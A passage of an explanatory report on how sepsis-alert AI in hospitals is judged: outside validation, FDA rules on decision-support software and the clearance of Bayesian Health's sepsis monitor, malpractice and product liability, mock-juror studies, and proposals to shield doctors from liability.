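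Sellers' figures are sometimes accurate. Outside researchers broadly confirmed Epic's figures for its second sepsis model, but those for the first held up much less well. A hospital that read only Epic's documents could not have known which figures to trust.

Defenders of the present arrangement reply that engineers outside the company can provide the missing check. Hospital data scientists have the patients' records and the model's scores, and do not work for the seller. Karandeep Singh's team at Michigan was one such group. At Mass General Brigham, researchers ran Epic's second model without showing clinicians the scores, a cleaner test than most companies could arrange on their own. These teams can also publish their results, so hospitals without data scientists can benefit from them.

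Hospitals and university teams have their own interests, though. A hospital that has paid for a product and advertised it may not welcome a bad result, and some university teams develop rival models. The researchers who studied TREWS and CONCERN worked at universities but had also built the systems, so they were not independent of them. Many hospitals also have no team able to run such a test.

Getting access to information about the software is the harder problem. An outside team can count missed cases, as Michigan's did, but it may be unable to tell which ones were due to late blood results unless it knows how the software handles missing data. English hospitals are entitled to the manufacturer's safety case, which should help. But Safehand reports that some manufacturers are slow to provide it, and that hospitals can struggle to find out when a new release is coming and to get the revised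 safety case.

Outsiders may also have to rely on the seller to tell them how to run a fair test. The researchers who tested Epic's second model at four health systems took the company's advice on which early scores to ignore, and so left out some sepsis cases.

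## Which systems do regulators judge, and what proof do they accept?

A regulator can keep a product off the market until its maker supplies evidence that hospitals and outside researchers can only ask for. In the United States, the FDA has this power over medical devices, including some software. Its authority depends on what the law counts as a device, and for years this was unclear enough that companies could sell sepsis alerts without FDA review.

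### Which software counts as a medical device?

The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 removed several kinds of software from the legal definition of a device. Some exclusions are simple, such as the one for electronic patient records. The hardest to apply covers clinical decision support, software that gives a clinician information or advice about a patient's care. In *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026) list four conditions that this software must meet to stay outside the definition.

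Decision support software counts as a device unless it meets all four of the following conditions. It must not analyse medical images, or signals from monitors and laboratory instruments. It must work with medical information, such as a patient's symptoms and test results or a clinical guideline. It must support or provide recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease. The professional must also be able to check the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

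The condition about independent checking divides authority between clinicians and the regulator. Congress left it to doctors to catch mistakes when they can follow the software's reasoning; otherwise, the FDA examines the product before anyone may sell it. Abbott would call this a split jurisdiction. Congress let the FDA decide much of where the boundary lies.

Whether decision-support software counts as a medical device depends partly on how often it receives a measurement. The FDA's guidance (2026) treats a single blood glucose result as medical information, but a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern, and software that analyses a pattern counts as a device. The agency acknowledges a continuum between the two. Under the guidance, software is a device if it reads hourly heart rates and oxygen levels from a patient's record and warns staff that the patient is getting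 worse.

The FDA published drafts of its interpretation of the statute in 2017 and 2019 and a final version in September 2022. Under the 2022 version, software counted as a device if it gave a single answer rather than a list of options, or if it was meant for time-critical decisions. According to the law firm Covington, critics, including a senator who now chairs the Senate's health committee, argued that the FDA had added conditions that were not in the statute. The list requirement also seemed to force developers to add alternatives that no doctor should choose when only one treatment suited a patient.

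In January 2026 the FDA revised the guidance. The FDA still reads the law as requiring software to offer more than one option, but it no longer intends to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. For example, a program may now recommend one particular antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The National Law Review points out that the FDA does not explain how it will judge whether a recommendation is the only appropriate one.

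The FDA mostly moved its rule on urgent decisions from one condition to another. It dropped most of the wording that made time-critical software fail the condition about recommendations, and put the rule under the condition about independent checking, reasoning that a clinician who must act at once has no time to check anything. Covington concludes that the FDA treats urgent software as it did before, and that developers still have no definition of "time-critical".

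In the FDA's examples, a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can benefit from the new policy, but one that uses the same information to predict an event in the next 24 hours cannot. Software that recommends a treatment pathway for chronic back pain can also benefit, while similar software for back pain after an injury remains under FDA oversight.

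### Why sepsis alerts are devices

The FDA's guidance classifies software as a device if it analyses a patient's information to detect a life-threatening condition, such as stroke or sepsis, and raises an alarm. The FDA considers the alarm a specific diagnostic output that supports an urgent decision. The new leniency towards single recommendations does not exempt these alarms, because it applies only to software whose reasoning a clinician has time to check.

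This classification does not depend on whether the software uses AI. A company selling an alert based on qSOFA, the simple rule in the Saudi trial, would face the same problem. Covington notes that the guidance does not discuss AI, and the FDA addressed generative AI only in a separate paper in August 2026.

The rule on urgent decisions is based on a concern about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestions. A clinician may follow a wrong alert, or fail to act because no alert appeared. The FDA argues that the bias grows when there is no time to consider other information. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Cooley, responds that doctors make urgent decisions all the time, and that the FDA supports its concern with one 2004 article from an aeronautics institute.

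Cooley is right that this is weak support, and the evidence from sepsis alerts points partly the other way. Staff at one health system acknowledged only 13% of Epic's alerts, and clinicians using TREWS dismissed many alerts about patients who did have sepsis. Relying too little on an alert may be as common as relying too much. But the FDA's conclusion doesn't really depend on automation bias. The statutory test is whether a clinician can review the basis for a recommendation, and a nurse with a few minutes cannot review a score built from a hundred inputs, however sceptical she is.

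Even if sepsis alerts are devices, hospitals used many of them without FDA review. MedCity News' *How Bayesian Health's Sepsis AI Tool Is Decreasing Alerts & Saving Lives* (2026) explains that hospitals ran them as general decision support. The law made this easy. Until September 2022 the FDA had published only drafts of its interpretation of the statute, and even the final guidance is not binding, so a company can argue that the statute means something else. Before April 2024 there was also no device class for sepsis software, so a company that wanted clearance had no similar product to compare its own with. Seeking review meant years of work, and a maker could start selling without it by describing its alert as decision support.

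Bayesian Health (2026), Suchi Saria's company, announced in May 2026 that its TREWS-based monitor was the first continuous AI sepsis monitor to receive clearance. If that is right, Epic's sepsis model, which also updates its score throughout a patient's stay, had spread to hundreds of hospitals without clearance.

Hospitals want the exclusion for decision support to stay broad. In a letter to the FDA on 13 August 2026, the American Hospital Association (2026), which represents nearly 5,000 hospitals and other health organizations, described such software as only one of many inputs to a clinician's decision. It supported the new policy on single recommendations and asked the agency to make it permanent, because the policy is only a decision not to enforce the rules, which a later FDA could withdraw. The association did not mention time-critical alerts, so it did not challenge the rule that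 makes a sepsis alert a device.

The association also asked for risk-based standards that vendors of AI devices would use to measure how their products perform after installation. Both requests serve hospitals' interests, because hospitals would get decision support sooner and vendors would do more of the checking. The request about vendors is still reasonable, because many hospitals have nobody who can test a model.

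### A device class for sepsis software

Most new devices of moderate risk reach the American market through a 510(k) submission, named after a section of the device law. The maker shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. A maker with no suitable predicate can instead file a De Novo request. The FDA then weighs the risks of the new kind of device and decides what controls it needs. If the FDA grants the request, later products can use the new device as their predicate.

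The company Prenosis followed the De Novo route with Sepsis ImmunoScore, software that uses up to 22 facts from a patient's record to calculate a risk score and place the patient in one of four risk categories. It is only for patients whose doctors already suspect sepsis and have ordered a blood culture, so it is not meant to detect cases that everyone has missed. On 2 April 2024 the FDA (2024) granted Prenosis's request (file number DEN230036) and created a class called "software device to aid in the prediction or diagnosis of sepsis".

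The FDA identified four risks. The algorithm might put a patient in the wrong category, it might work badly for some groups of patients, clinicians might misread its output or rely on it too much, and the input data might be poor or missing. To control these risks, every product in the class must meet seven requirements, known as special controls.

| Special control | What the maker has to provide |
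|---|---|
| Clinical testing | Results on representative patients whose data played no part in training; a clinically justified reference standard and performance goals; an account of the adjudication; results by site and patient group; all adverse events |
| Non-clinical testing | Evidence of how the output changes when inputs vary or are missing, and that risk scores rise consistently with risk |
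| Software checks | Verification, validation and a hazard analysis |
| Human factors | Evidence that the intended users can operate the device and interpret its results correctly |
| Display | The information needed to interpret each result, shown alongside it |
| Labelling | The data and results behind the device, the groups and situations in which it may do worse, and warnings not to rely on it alone or use it to track a patient's response to treatment |
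| Postmarket plan | Regular checks of performance in real use, a search for the causes of any change, and a way to tell users how the device is currently performing |

The list combines much of what clinicians and engineers ask for separately. The adjudication must satisfy clinicians, and the hazard analysis comes from safety engineering. The test for missing inputs could show what happens when a blood result arrives late. The postmarket plan is included because a good result before sale may not last.

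A maker may propose its own reference standard and performance goals if it can justify them clinically, because the FDA did not choose a definition of sepsis or set a minimum sensitivity. The maker may also run the study itself. It must keep the test data separate from the training data, but the controls do not require external validation by people who do not work for the maker. They also do not require evidence that patients do better with the device, which is the proof many clinicians care about most.

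### The clearance of Bayesian Health's monitor

On 30 April 2026 the FDA cleared Bayesian Health's Sepsis Flagging Device (file number K250680) under the new class, with ImmunoScore as the predicate. The main public account of the evidence is a summary that the company prepared and the FDA (2026) published with its decision.

ImmunoScore makes a single prediction after a doctor has ordered a blood culture, whereas the Bayesian device monitors every adult in the emergency department or hospital, whether or not anyone suspects sepsis. The Bayesian device uses 115 inputs and makes a new prediction within an hour of new data reaching the record. When the risk is high enough, it displays a flag that reads "Sepsis Risk High".

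The company tested it on 7,732 hospital encounters at four hospitals. An encounter is one emergency department visit or one hospital stay, so some of the 7,298 patients appear more than once. For the reference standard, a computer first identified encounters in which the patient clearly did not have sepsis, using criteria that infectious disease physicians had fixed in advance. Physicians then reviewed the remaining encounters and decided whether each patient had sepsis and, if so, when it began.

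This procedure saved physicians from reading thousands of records of patients with no sign of the disease. But if the computer wrongly ruled out a septic patient, physicians might never review that patient's record, and the patient would then count as healthy in the results. To guard against this, physicians also reviewed some of the cases the computer had ruled out, without knowing how it had sorted them. The summary does not include the number of errors they found.

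| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 185 | 48 | 233 |
| No sepsis | 784 | 6,715 | 7,499 |
| Total | 969 | 6,763 | 7,732 |

The device flagged 185 of the 233 septic encounters (79.4%) and did not flag 6,715 of the 7,499 others (89.5%). These percentages correspond to sensitivity and specificity but appear in the summary as positive and negative "percent agreement", more cautious terms that suit a comparison with physicians' opinions. For every 1,000 encounters, the device correctly flagged about 24, missed 6 and raised false alarms on 101.

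To meet the study's preset pass mark, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval had to be above 80% for both sensitivity and specificity. Specificity passed, with a lower end of 88.8%. Sensitivity was 79.4% and failed, with an interval from 74.2% to 84.6%. To pass, the device would have had to flag about 198 of the septic encounters, 13 more than it did. The interval was wide because the study had few septic patients, but a larger study with the same sensitivity would also have failed, since 79.4% is below 80%.

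The summary acknowledges the failure but states that "the totality of device performance, including flag-level performance" established equivalence to ImmunoScore, and the FDA agreed. A patient can receive several flags during one stay, and flag-level performance is the share of individual flags that were correct. Of the 1,895 flags the device raised in the study, 221 (11.7%) were for a septic patient and came at about the right time.

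"About the right time" is a generous standard, because a flag counted as correct if it came within 24 hours before or after the onset of sepsis. A flag that appeared ten hours after onset, when the patient was perhaps already on antibiotics, would have counted as correct. The device's inputs also include medications, procedures and requests for specialist advice, any of which may reflect a doctor's own suspicion. The use of such inputs was a large part of the criticism of Epic's first model.

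Company officials describe the product as the first cleared AI device to detect sepsis before clinicians suspect it, according to CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*. The published figures cannot confirm this, because they do not show how many correct flags came before the first order for a culture or antibiotics. The TREWS studies give some reason to think many came earlier, but the clearance summary does not cite them.

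### Comparing the figures with Epic's

For Bayesian Health's device, 11.7% of individual flags were correct. Michigan researchers found a positive predictive value of 12% for Epic's first model, but that figure is the share of flagged hospitalizations that involved sepsis. Because the two percentages measure different things, their similarity doesn't show that the products are equally good.

The closest match to Epic's figure is the share of flagged encounters that involved sepsis. For the Bayesian device, that was 185 of 969, or about 19%. The share would be slightly higher if the device flagged any of the 48 missed patients at the wrong time, because their encounters would then count as flagged encounters with sepsis.

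Sepsis was also rarer in the Bayesian study than at Michigan (3% of encounters compared with 7%), and this lower rate reduces the device's positive predictive value. If 700 of 10,000 encounters involved sepsis, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the device would flag about 556 of the 700 septic encounters and 972 of the other 9,300. Its positive predictive value would then be 556 of 1,528, or about 36%.

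That is three times Epic's figure, but this comparison isn't fair either. Epic's model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, and the Bayesian device might too. Michigan identified sepsis cases using surveillance criteria and billing codes, while Bayesian Health mainly used physicians' verdicts. Epic has also replaced the model that Michigan tested. Only a study that ran both current products on the same patients, with the same definition of sepsis and the same time limits, could show which is better.

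### Was the decision sound?

The first argument for the FDA is that applying the pass mark strictly could have favoured a version of the device that was worse for nurses. The device's specificity was 89.5%, well above the required level of just over 80%. Lowering the threshold for raising a flag would have caught more septic patients, perhaps enough to meet the sensitivity requirement. It would also have raised more false alarms, but the study could have had nearly twice as many and still passed.

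The Bayesian device also has a harder task than its predicate, because it screens everyone who comes in, 3% of whom have sepsis, rather than only patients whom a doctor already suspects of having it. We would expect a lower share of its flags to be correct even if the underlying model were just as good. Refusing clearance would have turned away a company that had submitted to review without protecting patients from unreviewed alerts, since hospitals could have kept using products whose makers had never sought clearance. Any hospital can also read about the failed criterion in the public summary.

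Critics can reply that a preset criterion is meant to stop people from finding reasons to accept a disappointing result. If the balance between missed cases and false alarms was wrong, the company could have chosen a different threshold, or argued for a different pass mark, before it saw the data. It is also hard for a product to fail a test of its "totality" when nobody has defined failure in advance. Flag-level performance, which helped the application succeed, had no published pass mark, and the summary calls 11.7% equivalent to ImmunoScore's performance without giving ImmunoScore's figure.

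The use of the predicate is open to a similar objection. The summary treats the two groups of patients as different enough to excuse a low share of correct flags, but also concludes that the differences between the devices raise no different questions of safety. Unlike a score for patients already suspected of having sepsis, an alert that monitors every patient raises the question of how many false alarms a ward can tolerate before staff stop responding. The FDA may have considered this, since Saria told MedCity News that the company spent years working with the agency on issues including alert fatigue and the definition of sepsis, but the public summary contains none of that reasoning. The next company to seek clearance can name the Bayesian device as its predicate, and may argue that a sensitivity of 79% is now good enough.

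The FDA's decision seems easier to defend than its explanation. The shortfall was small, and the false-alarm rate was much better than the study required. But how many missed cases to accept in exchange for fewer false alarms is a policy question, as Jasanoff argued about regulatory science in general, and the FDA presented its answer as a matter of technical equivalence. Critics would have had less to object to if the agency had published the lowest sensitivity it would have accepted and explained why.

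CIDRAP quotes a Bayesian Health executive as saying, in the company's press release, that "missing a single case is catastrophic". No sepsis alert on the market would meet that standard, including Bayesian Health's own, which missed about one case in five.

Saria herself called clearance "only the floor", because an alert that does not change what clinicians do will not improve outcomes. The FDA did not require the company to show that its alert would improve them. MedCity News reports that at MemorialCare, a hospital group that uses the product, the death rate was 3.6 percentage points lower when clinicians responded to the alert. That comparison has the same weakness as the TREWS study.

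### The European route

In the European Union, the maker of a device that needs outside review hires a notified body, often a private company, which a national government has designated to check products against EU law. No central EU agency clears devices as the FDA does. AI medical devices will also have to meet the requirements for high-risk systems in the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, alongside device law, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. Those requirements were due to apply to devices from August 2027, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 August 2028, largely because the technical standards were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. Notified bodies expect to check a device against both laws in one procedure, but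 their association, Team-NB, warns that they may first need a new designation under the AI Act. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos* (2026) reports that the European Parliament is due to vote in December 2026 on simplifying device law. TÜV-Verband, an association of German testing companies, warns in *Medizinprodukte* that the member states' version of the reform would mean fewer independent checks, though its members have a commercial interest in such checks.

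## How do lawyers and courts judge whether an AI system was safe?

If a sepsis alert contributes to a death, the courts decide who is responsible, even if the FDA cleared the alert. Courts mostly act only after harm has occurred. A judge or jury hears about one patient and decides whether somebody behaved unreasonably, considering the model's accuracy only as far as it bears on that decision. A hospital may therefore have to pay damages for carelessly installing a good model, even though patients may have no valid claim over a much worse one that misses one case in five.

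### What an injured patient has to prove

Most claims against doctors and hospitals are for negligence. The patient must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell below the standard of care and so caused the injury, as Mello and Guha explain in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (2024). The standard of care is what a reasonably careful professional would have done in the same circumstances. In American trials, each side usually hires medical experts to testify about this standard, and the jury decides which experts to believe.

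Courts traditionally compared a doctor with what others in the specialty customarily did. In 2024 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law many judges follow, proposed asking instead what care similar providers regard as competent. Mello quotes the institute's reasoning in *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*: "It should be no defense that many other providers render similarly deficient care." In a hospital where staff ignore most sepsis alerts, a doctor who ignored one could say that colleagues did the same. That would not be enough under the proposed standard, though an expert could still testify that most of the alerts deserved to be ignored.

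Causation may be harder to prove than carelessness. In the TREWS study, prompt confirmation of an alert was associated with about 19% fewer deaths. Even if the quick response caused that whole reduction, it would have saved only about 19 of every 100 patients who died after a slow response. American courts generally ask whether the error more likely than not caused the death, and 19% is far below half. The family's expert would need evidence from the patient's own record that he was one of the 19. Some states let families claim for a lost chance of survival, which can be less than half. In other states, it could be that no single family can prove that ignoring an alert killed their relative, even if the alerts save many lives.

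### Two alerts and two lawsuits

Suppose the three o'clock alert about the man recovering from bowel surgery is correct. The doctor on duty attributes his fever and fast pulse to the operation and dismisses the alert, and the man dies of sepsis. On another ward, a sepsis alert is wrong. A woman is breathless from heart failure, but her doctor follows the alert and orders several litres of fluid, which fills her lungs and kills her.

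| Claim | Correct alert overridden | Wrong alert followed | Expert evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malpractice, against the doctor | Dismissed the alert without a proper examination | Gave fluid without checking for heart failure | A doctor in the same specialty, on what competent colleagues would have done |
| Negligence, against the hospital | Set the threshold so low that staff stopped responding | Did not tell staff how often alerts are wrong | A data scientist or safety officer, on testing, training and upkeep |
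| Product liability, against the developer | Hard to bring because the alert was right, unless the display was unclear | Sold an alert that mistakes heart failure for sepsis, or gave no warning of it | A software engineer, on a safer design |

Accuracy figures would come up in both trials. At Michigan, about one in eight alerts from the first Epic model was correct. The man's family could argue that a one-in-eight chance of a deadly illness justifies ten minutes at the bedside. The doctor's expert could reply that fever is common after surgery and that the previous seven alerts had been false.

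The woman's family might also sue the developer under product liability law, which covers harm from defective products. In most states they would have to show that a reasonable, safer design existed. They could propose a model trained on data from more patients with heart failure, but they would need to show that it would have stayed silent that night. Courts have also been reluctant to treat software as a product, because it is not tangible. The European Union's 2024 product liability directive explicitly covers software, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to change their laws.

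Developers can also argue that a trained clinician stood between the product and the patient. This "learned intermediary" defence comes from prescription drug cases, where a manufacturer that properly warns the doctor need not warn each patient, because the doctor decides whether to prescribe. The defence depends on an adequate warning, so a developer that disclosed only an AUC would have a weaker defence than one that explained which patients trigger false alarms. It also fits sepsis alerts badly, because it relies on the clinician's judgement, and the FDA's reason for regulating these alerts is that clinicians have no time to check them.

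FDA review can block some claims. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that full premarket approval, the route for the riskiest devices, bars many claims under state law. The 510(k) route generally does not, so Bayesian Health's clearance would probably not protect the company. A patient's expert could even cite the public summary, which records that the device missed its sensitivity target.

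Contracts then determine who pays. In an indemnification clause, one party promises to cover the other's legal losses. Mello and Guha suggested that developers pay for errors in a model's output and hospitals pay for poor installation or misuse. They thought hospitals could insist on such terms because many developers were competing for their business. A small hospital may have less bargaining power if it buys its alert from the company that already supplies its patient-record software.

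Responsibility is even less clear when no alert appears. In a teaching case by Mello, a hospital stops having nurses screen patients for sepsis at the start of each shift and instead uses a more accurate AI tool that checks records every 15 minutes. The tool misses sepsis in one patient, Mr Park, whose underlying illnesses and recent surgery had given him unusual vital signs, and he dies. The developer can say that its tool outperforms the old method. The family can ask why the hospital did not tell nurses to keep screening as well, but they would still have to show that the nurses' less accurate screening would have caught his sepsis.

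### What the decided cases show

Mello and Guha reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries from AI and other software, including some from outside health care. The medical claims involved three kinds of software: faulty software for managing care or resources, software doctors consult when making decisions, and software inside devices such as infusion pumps.

In *Lowe v. Cerner*, the court upheld a claim that a confusing screen had misled physicians about what they had scheduled. The patient's side could point to a specific fault, but other claims often failed because plaintiffs showed only that software had produced a wrong result, not how or why. How an AI model produced a result is especially hard to reconstruct. Patients also struggled to prove that a doctor should have distrusted a particular output, because models perform differently for different groups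 of patients.

The closest case to a sepsis alert is *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems*, from Alabama in 2023. A heart screening program classified a young adult with a family history of congenital heart defects as "normal", and he died weeks later. The court let his family's claim against the physicians go to trial, on the argument that they should have scrutinized the result or reached the right answer themselves. It dismissed the ordinary negligence claim against the developer, partly because the developer's licence agreement, which the patient had never signed, left final decisions to the physicians.

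Courts disagree about whether developers can be held liable. Some have allowed negligence claims against them, but in a case outside medicine, a court held that algorithms are not products and that liability could infringe free speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued after her son, who had used a chatbot app, died by suicide. A federal judge in Florida treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed, and let the design claims proceed. The parties later settled, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

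In *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026), the researcher Martin Hilbert says that courts around the country are concluding that companies are responsible for what their AI systems do. *Garcia* supports this, but in *Sampson*, the medical case in the same article, the developer escaped liability. Courts have still issued very few judgments on medical AI, and they have tended to apply rulings about ordinary software to AI without distinguishing the two.

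### How mock jurors judge a doctor who disagrees with AI

With so few verdicts to study, researchers have asked members of the public to act as jurors. For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer recruited about 2,000 US adults in March 2020. Each read one of four versions of a story in which an AI system recommended a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer. The system advised either the standard dose or one five times higher, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. The patient was harmed in every version. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

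In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults in 2023. They added 248 German physicians because German courts appoint independent medical experts whose opinions often decide a case.

| What happened | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
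|---|---|---|---|
| AI advised the standard dose and the doctor agreed | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 |
| AI advised a non-standard dose and the doctor agreed | 5.09 | 5.16 | about 6.1 |
| AI advised a non-standard dose and the doctor gave the standard one | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 |
| AI advised the standard dose and the doctor gave a non-standard one | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 |

Doctors who rejected unorthodox AI advice and gave the standard dose were rated no better than doctors who followed the advice. Legal scholars had expected following it to be legally dangerous, because courts favour standard care. Doctors were rated worst when they departed from both the AI's advice and standard care, although among US adults the gap between that choice and the safest one shrank from 1.9 points to 0.7 in three years.

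These figures are only a rough guide to what would happen at a trial. Participants read a short story, heard no opposing experts and did not discuss the story with other jurors. Tobia and colleagues excluded about a third of those who finished, mostly for failing comprehension checks, but including them did not change the findings.

A radiology study is closer to the case of the overridden sepsis alert. According to AZmed, a company that sells AI for reading scans, 1,334 US adults read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used AI and whether the AI had found the abnormality. When the AI had found it, 72.9% judged against the radiologist. Michael Bernstein, the lead author, says in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that missing something AI caught could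 be worse for a radiologist than missing it without any AI. Penn State reports that the mock jurors were more lenient when the AI had also missed the abnormality, although the harm to the patient was the same.

Study participants judged radiologists who had disagreed with an AI less severely when told how often the AI was wrong, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* A doctor who dismissed a sepsis alert would therefore want the jury to hear the alert's positive predictive value. That figure matters because doctors are never sued for rightly ignoring false alarms, so the overridden alerts that reach court are mostly ones that turned out to be right.

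Some of the same researchers then tested whether the way a radiologist works with AI affects blame. In the experiment, described in Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, nearly 300 mock jurors considered a missed brain bleed that caused permanent damage. Almost 75% found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care if the radiologist reviewed the scan once, compared with 53% if the radiologist reviewed it twice. A hospital could reduce its legal risk by requiring a second review, but this would take time from other patients, and the experiment does not show that it catches more bleeds.

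### What doctors expect from the law

Doctors' beliefs about liability affect how they use AI, whether or not those beliefs are right. Mansi and Riedl (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*, interviewed ten US physicians about an imaginary system that recommends drug doses. "XAI" stands for explainable AI, which gives users reasons for its output. The researchers avoided legal language in their main questions to avoid steering the answers.

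All ten worried that doctors would rely on the system without thinking, which could amount to negligence. One imagined treating a patient with chest pain for acid reflux on the computer's advice and missing a heart attack. Most said they would disregard the AI if its advice conflicted with their own judgment, because following it might expose them to more liability. The mock-juror studies suggest that disregarding the AI could instead increase their liability when its advice turns out to be right.

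Besides an account of how the model had reached its answer, the physicians wanted the relevant guidelines, independent references and other specialists' notes, which they already use to justify decisions. One felt safer prescribing after documenting a conversation with the patient's specialist and did not know whether an AI recommendation would offer similar protection. Another feared that a lawyer would later use a record of accepted and rejected recommendations. But Mello advises hospitals to keep such a record, including the model's inputs, outputs and version, and the clinician's reasons.

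Designers who respond to these wishes may build a safer system, because a doctor who can see the guideline and the patient's history can more easily catch an error. They may instead build one that is mainly good at producing a defensible record. A sample of ten physicians, recruited partly through the researchers' contacts, cannot show which outcome is more likely.

### Should doctors who use AI as intended be protected?

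In November 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended harms a patient. The policy would require AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance, Bettelheim reports. It would also hold hospitals, insurers and vendors responsible for harmful errors that result when they require doctors to use a particular product. The AMA's framework from the previous month had already divided responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems and criticized vendors' indemnification clauses (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*).

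The AMA's best examples are errors a doctor cannot see. An AI system might make a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results, or misjudge the urgency of a case before the attending doctor knows about it. If the hospital also requires its staff to use the system, the doctor did not choose the tool and had no fair chance to catch the mistake.

Patients have reason to object to a broader shield because it would remove the defendant they can most easily sue and leave them to pursue a developer, the party that escaped liability in *Sampson*. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor, told Medical Brief that patients may struggle to learn how an AI product works, propose a reasonable alternative design or prove that the product caused the harm. Hospitals and developers may also blame each other, or rely on contracts that reallocate liability. Compulsory insurance ensures that a developer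 can pay, but it does not make the case against the developer easier to prove.

A liability shield could also weaken doctors' incentive to check the AI's output. Kusterbeck gives the example of a patient in early sepsis whom an AI tool clears to go home, while an experienced emergency doctor senses that something is wrong. The AMA itself adopted policies in June 2026 that AI should assist physicians and remain under their oversight. If oversight is part of the intended use, a doctor who follows a wrong alert without checking it has not used the product as intended and would get no protection. If "as intended" only means following the instructions on the screen, the law would excuse the doctor's failure to check, which oversight is supposed to prevent.

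Developers object for different reasons: they do not examine the patient, and the hospital usually sets the threshold and decides how many staff respond. Even a sepsis alert that saves more patients than it harms would miss some, and a developer that had to pay for every miss but received nothing for the lives saved might raise its prices or leave the market. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, is already asking the FDA to avoid monitoring duties that add burdens regardless of a product's actual risk. The developers' objections are weaker for faults that only they could have found, such as a model that treats a missing blood result as normal.

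A narrower law would be easier to justify. It could protect doctors from errors they could not reasonably have detected, especially in tools they were required to use, while leaving them responsible for alerts they could have checked. Negligence law already tends to do this, since a doctor is liable only for acting unreasonably, but a statute would spare doctors from having to show in court that they acted reasonably. The proposals on insurance and disclosure would help patients whether or not the law shielded doctors from liability.

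### When an error rate becomes a consumer protection issue

Government lawyers can act before anyone is injured. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose generative AI summarizes hospital patients' conditions and treatment for staff. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. A hallucination is false information that the model generates. Paxton alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals, in breach of the state's law against deceptive trade practices. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty.

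Paxton needed only to argue that the company had misled its customers, whereas a malpractice lawyer would have needed a patient injured by a false summary. The dispute was therefore about how the company measured its error rate, including what counts as "severe", who decides and how many summaries somebody checked. Even if they found no severe errors, reviewers would have to read about 300,000 summaries to be 95% confident that the true rate was below 1 in 100,000. At three minutes each, that would take 15,000 hours.

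Under the five-year agreement, Pieces must define any such measure in its marketing and explain how it calculated the figure, or hire an independent auditor to check its claims. It must also tell customers about known harmful uses of its products. The agreement sets no maximum error rate, so Pieces would comply even if it sold an error-prone product, as long as it advertised the product honestly. Because the parties settled, no court ruled on whether the advertised rate was false, and the terms do not bind other companies, though those companies do have a reason to keep evidence for their own figures.

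### Do courts set safety standards?

Courts have had few cases from which to set a standard for AI in hospitals. Mello points out that few negligent injuries lead to claims, and most malpractice suits end in settlement. Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools*, call the signals from case law "somewhat faint". Even when a jury finds against the doctor who dismissed the alert, it does not decide what sensitivity a model needs or how many false alarms a ward should tolerate, and another jury may decide a similar case differently.

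Defenders of the courts can reply that people change their behaviour long before a judgment. Lawyers settle cases based on what they expect a jury to do, and a hospital may decide on the same basis whether to buy a tool or require a second reading. Mello also notes that liability tends to fill the gap where regulation is thin, as it was in the years when hospitals ran sepsis alerts without FDA review. But people can misjudge what a jury would do, as the physicians who planned to disregard AI for their own protection may have done. Fear of a lawsuit can lead a hospital to test its alert properly or only to add a disclaimer, and a judge may never review either choice.

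Lawsuits may contribute more by uncovering evidence. A patient's lawyers can ask a court to order a developer to hand over internal tests and complaints from other hospitals, material that outside researchers could not obtain about Epic's first model. But settlement terms often keep those documents confidential, so the next hospital to consider the product may never see them.

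## How did the professions respond to the idea of testing AI like a doctor?

On August 18, 2026, the FDA asked the public whether it should judge some AI products much as medicine judges doctors, with an examination, a period of supervised practice and later checks. The idea applies to medical devices that use generative AI, which produces text or other content instead of a score. Most of the more than 1,000 AI devices the FDA has authorized are not generative, according to MedTech Dive. In December 2025, the FDA cleared a device from UpDoc that does use a language model, through the ordinary 510(k) route. The device converses freely with patients but follows a fixed protocol underneath, according to *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies win clearance.

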